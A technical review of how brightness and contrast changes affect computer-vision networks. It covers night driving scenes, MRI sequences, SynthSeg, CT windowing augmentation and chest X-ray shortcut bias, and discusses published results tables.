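*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists underexposure, noise, poorer colour and motion blur among the problems in driving images taken in bad light. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) adds glare and overexposure from vehicle lights. *NPSim* (2025) simulates night images from daytime ones by reconstructing the scene's geometry and accounting for real-world light sources, which would be unnecessary if a tone curve were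 enough.

### Detectors trained by day and tested at night

*Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) tested object detectors trained on clear daytime scenes. It scored them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections, averaged over the kinds of object. The paper's own method, which adds generated training images with realistic headlight reflections, scored 40.2 percent on clear nights and 20.2 percent on rainy nights. The score for cars fell from 65.2 percent on clear nights to 41.9 percent on rainy ones, and the score for motorbikes on rainy nights was 2.2 percent.

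Both sets of night pictures are dark, so darkness alone is unlikely to explain why the score halved between them. Rain, reflections and blurred outlines are more likely causes, although the rainy pictures may also be darker or show different traffic.

*TTA-DAME* (2025) reports that darkening daytime images is enough to train a classifier to tell day from night. The system then passes night images to a separate detector built for them. Overall brightness is evidently a good clue that an image shows a night scene, but a network that copes with darkened daytime images may still miss objects in real night images. The road-intersection system also uses separate day and night models, partly because its night data contain much less traffic.

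Real night seems to harm performance much more than artificial darkness does. Extreme darkening barely affected the vision-language models in Saxena and colleagues' study, while the ordinary DeepLabv3+ network in Stracke and colleagues' study lost most of its daylight score on real night scenes. But the models and tasks differed, and labelling every pixel is much harder than answering a multiple-choice question, so comparing the two drops doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the noise and lamps in real night scenes.

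*DarkDriving* (2026) now provides the data for a proper measurement, with 9,538 pairs of precisely aligned pictures of the same view by day and at night. A researcher could fit the increasing curve that best turns each day picture into its night partner, then test one detector on the day picture, the curve-darkened copy and the real night picture. The drop in performance from the day picture to the darkened copy would show the effect of global darkening, and any further drop on the real night picture would show the effect of everything else. The result would have limited scope, because the pictures come from a closed test field and the labels cover only cars.

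### MRI sequences reorder the tissues

An MRI scanner records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. Their strength depends on the tissue, but also on the receiving coil, the amplifier and the sequence (the timing of the pulses that excite the nuclei). Software then scales the result to a convenient range, so the same tissue might have a unitless value of 300 on one machine and 900 on another. The coil also picks up signals from some parts of the body more strongly than from others, which creates a smooth brightness gradient called a bias field. Like a shadow in a photograph, it can reverse which of two distant pixels is brighter.

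Hesse, Kuling and colleagues (2019) observe in *Intensity augmentation for domain transfer of whole breast segmentation in MRI* that networks trained on one type of scanner appear to work well on another if both use a very similar T1-weighted protocol. T1-weighted and T2-weighted sequences emphasise different physical properties of tissue, and FLAIR is a T2-weighted sequence that suppresses the signal from fluid. The next table uses invented but typical values for the brain.

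| Tissue | T1-weighted | T2-weighted | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Grey matter | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| White matter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

T2 reverses the brightness order of the three tissues in T1, much like a photographic negative, while FLAIR swaps only grey and white matter. Replacing pixel values by their ranks would still give three different inputs, so invariance to every increasing function does not help here. Adding invariance to negatives would handle T2 but not FLAIR.

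*Improve Cross-Modality Segmentation by Treating T1-Weighted MRI Images as Inverted CT Scans* (2024) directly tested how the order of intensity values affects a network built to outline kidneys and kidney tumours in CT scans. The network received MRI scans, first as recorded and then with their values inverted. The score is the Dice coefficient, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) the network marks correctly, FP the number it marks wrongly and FN the number it misses. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect outline.

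| MRI scan | Region | As recorded | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | The two kidney regions | At most 0.03 | 0.76 and 0.71 |
| T1-weighted | Tumour | At most 0.03 | 0.45 |
| T2-weighted | The two kidney regions | 0.57 and 0.63 | At most 0.10 |
| T2-weighted | Tumour | 0.11 | At most 0.10 |

Inverting the brightness of the MRI scans with a single subtraction made a useless CT network fairly good on T1 scans but ruined its performance on T2 scans. Inversion left the shapes unchanged, so the network must have depended heavily on which tissue was brighter. A second CT network, TotalSegmentator, did significantly better on inverted T1 scans after the software also reset the background to black. This makes sense because the air around the body is dark in both MRI and CT, so even for T1 scans the order of brightness is not completely reversed between the two.

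Heart scans are a harder case. *Reverse Imaging for Wide-spectrum Generalization of Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2025) reports that blood alternates between bright and dark within a single acquisition of MOLLI, a method for measuring T1 in heart muscle. Networks trained on the usual heart sequence can fail completely on these images, even after extensive augmentation. *CrossPan* (2026) found a similar failure for the pancreas when networks trained on T1 scans were tested on T2 scans. Training methods meant to improve generalisation helped only sporadically. Foundation models pretrained on large image collections did better, which *CrossPan* attributes to their reliance on shape instead of sequence-specific brightness. That is plausible, but these models also differ from the others in size and training data.

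Augmentation worked much better for segmenting the breast. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on T1 scans and tested it on T2 scans. Style transfer and intensity remapping during training raised the Dice score from 0.71 to 0.90, close to the 0.92 of a network trained on T2 scans. The task may be easier because much of the breast's outline borders air, which is dark in both sequences.

### SynthSeg and training on random contrasts

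Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, went further and trained a brain-outlining network without any real scans. Each training example starts from a map that labels every voxel with its brain structure:

1. Deform the map at random.
2. Draw a mean brightness between 0 and 255 and a spread between 0 and 35 for each label, and fill the label's voxels with random values from that distribution.
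3. Multiply the image by a random bias field, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and apply a random gamma change.
4. Blur and coarsen the image to imitate thick slices, then train the network to recover the labels.

The gamma change in step 3 preserves the order of brightness, but step 2 does not. Because the means are independent, grey matter is brighter than white matter in about half of the examples, and any three tissues appear in each of the six possible orders equally often. Relative brightness therefore doesn't help the network identify tissues, so it has to rely on boundaries, shape and position.

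The table compares SynthSeg with a network trained on real T1 scans and with SIFA, which needs retraining on unlabelled scans for each new kind of image. Scores are average Dice coefficients.

| Test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | SIFA | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training dataset | 0.91 | Not tested | 0.88 |
| T1, from seven other datasets | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| T2 | Cannot segment them | 0.82 | 0.86 |
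| Proton density | Cannot segment them | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR | Cannot segment them | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CT | Cannot segment them | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The network trained on real scans had the same design as SynthSeg and the same random deformations, bias fields and intensity augmentation. It still couldn't handle other sequences, which is good evidence that training with random gamma changes doesn't make a network robust to changes in which tissues are brighter than others. Training with random contrasts does, but it lowered the score on familiar scans by 3 points.

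SynthSeg scored 0.88 on T1 scans and 0.86 on T2 scans of the same 15 people, so differences between patients can't explain the small drop. The lower scores on FLAIR and CT scans may have little to do with contrast, because the FLAIR slices were 5 millimetres apart and the CT slices were 3 millimetres apart, instead of 1, and the CT scans came from only six people.

Billot and colleagues' network scored lower when they trained it on realistic images instead of unrealistic ones. Retraining it for each kind of scan, with matching contrast and resolution, lowered the average score by 2.6 points. Restricting the mean brightness to between 50 and 200 and narrowing the spread lowered it by 2.1 points. Leaving out the bias field, which simulates variation in scans that no single curve can describe, lowered it by 3.7 points.

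### Hounsfield units

SynthSeg can ignore the brightness of each tissue because its task is to draw outlines. In CT, the brightness itself can be part of the diagnosis. A CT scanner measures how strongly each voxel absorbs X-rays, μ, and converts this to Hounsfield units (HU). Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2023), in *View it like a radiologist*, give the formula

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air).

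Water is therefore 0 and air −1000 on every calibrated scanner. The conversion uses only a gain and an offset, and these two reference materials fix both, so standardisation has little left to correct.

Standardisation or ranking can instead remove useful information. A dark spot in liver tissue of 110 HU could be a cyst, which is mostly water and might measure 10 HU, or a solid tumour, which might measure 60 HU. If the image contains only the spot and the surrounding liver, the spot has the lowest ranks in either case, so a network given ranks can't use brightness to tell a cyst from a tumour. Standardising such an image has the same effect if the cyst and tumour are the same size. In a scan of the whole abdomen, other organs would give some indication of the original scale. Augmentation can do similar damage, since a random offset of 50 HU gives the cyst the tumour's value but keeps the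 label "cyst".

Contrast agent makes the absolute values less dependable. Doctors inject it to make blood vessels and organs show up, and after 50 to 70 seconds it raises the liver's value by at least 50 HU. The increase varies with the timing and the patient. Many tumours take up the agent differently from healthy liver, so its effect isn't a single increasing function of the original values.

Before a network receives a CT scan, software usually clips it to a window, the range of values that matters for the task, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. For example, a window 169 Hounsfield units (HU) wide and centred on 65 HU covers liver tumours, and everything below about −20 HU becomes 0. If augmentation then adds 0.2 to the clipped image, air in the bowel also becomes 0.2, the value that normally represents tissue at about 14 HU. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness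 in CT* (Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by moving or resizing the window at random before clipping, so air stays at 0.

### A test of intensity augmentation on CT

In both papers, Østmo and colleagues trained networks to outline liver tumours, using one kind of intensity change at a time. The table shows average Dice scores on 303 scans from a different dataset. The 2D networks process single slices and the 3D network processes volumes.

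| Intensity change in training | 2D, 2023 | 2D, 2025 | 3D, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.402 | 0.445 | 0.577 |
| Gain | 0.419 | 0.426 | 0.516 |
| Contrast | 0.445 | 0.428 | 0.553 |
| Gamma | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.567 |
| Offset | 0.474 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Random shift of the window | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.605 |

In 2025, random gains lowered the 3D score by 0.061 and random contrast changes by 0.024, while random offsets helped the same network. The two drops would be expected if absolute values matter, but scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between training runs, so the evidence is only moderate.

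The 2023 results favour augmentation more, since every kind of intensity change did better than none. But the 2023 runs without intensity changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.127, compared with 0.036 for the corresponding runs in 2025. A few failed runs may have lowered their average and made every kind of change look better by comparison.

Combining changes mostly helped. In a separate comparison on the same test scans, a 3D network scored 0.507 without intensity augmentation and 0.544 with the combined brightness, contrast and gamma changes from nnU-Net, a widely used medical system. It scored 0.566 with random windows.

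Østmo and colleagues also separated the effect of disturbing the Hounsfield values from the effect of including tissue outside the usual window. Varying the window while preserving the Hounsfield values raised the score from 0.507 to 0.527. Disturbing the values inside a fixed window raised it to 0.542, and doing both raised it to 0.565. The larger gain from disturbing the values fits poorly with the researchers' argument that augmentation should respect the physical scale. The likely reason for the gain is that the timing of the contrast agent already makes absolute values unreliable, so it helps to train the network to rely on them less.

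Disturbing the values inside the fixed window increased the share of tumours found from 73.5 to 77.8 percent, but the share of marked spots that were tumours fell from 62.4 to 55.9 percent. More false alarms would be consistent with the network having lost part of a diagnostic clue. A more direct test would use scans taken without contrast agent and have the network make a distinction that depends on the Hounsfield value, such as whether a spot is a cyst or a tumour.

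Absolute values matter when the network's output is itself a CT scan. *Deep neural networks-based denoising models for CT imaging and their efficacy* (2021) found that rescaling the training data to run from 0 to 1 made some noise-removal networks reproduce Hounsfield units more accurately and others less accurately.

### Display windows on chest radiographs

An ordinary chest X-ray has no Hounsfield scale. Each pixel's value depends on the combined absorption of everything between the X-ray tube and the detector, the exposure, and the machine's processing. Radiologists still adjust the display window to bring out faint details.

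Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *WindowNet*, tested whether windows help a network recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with the finding higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Training on 12-bit images, which have 4,096 grey levels, gave an average AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.759 for 8-bit images. The best single window gave only 0.775. WindowNet, which learns 14 windows and combines them, reached 0.812.

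Only part of that last gain comes from windowing. The same enlarged network reached 0.790 without the clipping that defines a window, and 0.804 when it was also trained with random changes in brightness and contrast. On rare findings such as fractures, the published confidence intervals are much wider for the enlarged networks than for the baseline. This suggests that the networks may not all have been tested on the same images, so comparing the enlarged networks with each other is safer than comparing them with the baseline. All the images came from one institution.

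A gain in accuracy doesn't show that a network uses only medical information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that networks could recognise patients' race from chest X-rays, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. A network might therefore use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. This could lead to underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy.

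How the image was taken appears to be part of the explanation. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite Lotter's 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, which found that technical settings such as the view contribute strongly to the recognition of race. According to the title of Lotter's article, mitigating such factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen cite another study that identified race from the histogram of grey levels alone, without any anatomy.

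If networks predicted race mainly from an image's tone, changing the tone should make their predictions less accurate. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on about 34,000 frontal images, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's fixed internal representation. They compared ordinary images with images after local histogram equalisation, which equalises small tiles separately and limits noise amplification. They also tested images cropped to the lungs.

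| Preparation | Race AUC, same hospital | Race AUC, other hospital | Diagnosis AUC, same hospital | Diagnosis AUC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Local equalisation | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Cropping to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

Equalisation made no real difference to either task. The race scores are much lower than 0.92 because they measure only what a diagnostic network retained, not everything the image contains. The researchers had already removed side views and tried to limit bias in other ways, so there may have been little left for equalisation to remove. Local equalisation also applies a different curve in each part of the image, so this isn't a test of ranking.

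In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) applied histogram equalisation to all their chest X-rays before training. Full equalisation makes histograms nearly alike, yet the networks could apparently still recognise demographic attributes, since further augmentation with rotation, shearing, scaling and fisheye distortion weakened this ability. This augmentation, which changed shape rather than brightness, also reduced the differences in error rate between racial groups by 5.45 percent.

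### Scanner, hospital and patient mix

Which machine a hospital uses can depend on how ill the patient is. Very ill patients often have their chest X-rays taken in bed, from front to back, while others stand with their back to the X-ray tube. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and pointed out that the type of projection therefore reflects both the technique and how ill the patient is. Removing every trace of the projection could remove a real but indirect sign of severity.

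The same problem arises between hospitals. Suppose hospital A produces bright images and 40 percent of its patients have pneumonia, while hospital B produces dark images and only 5 percent do. A network trained on both can score well by using brightness to predict pneumonia. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 networks that learned to recognise where an image came from instead of the disease. If such a network does badly at hospital C, the cause could be the scanner, the patients or the way doctors label images. Matching patients by age and diagnosis helps, but it can't separate two factors that always occur together.

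Scanning the same person twice avoids differences between patients, as in SynthSeg's comparison of T1 and T2 scans. A second exposure would be hard to justify for radiographs, but a researcher could process one raw image with each hospital's settings and check whether the diagnosis changes. This would isolate the effect of processing, but not of the detector or the exposure. It also requires raw sensor data, which some public collections lack. Chest X-ray 14, for example, contains only 8-bit images.
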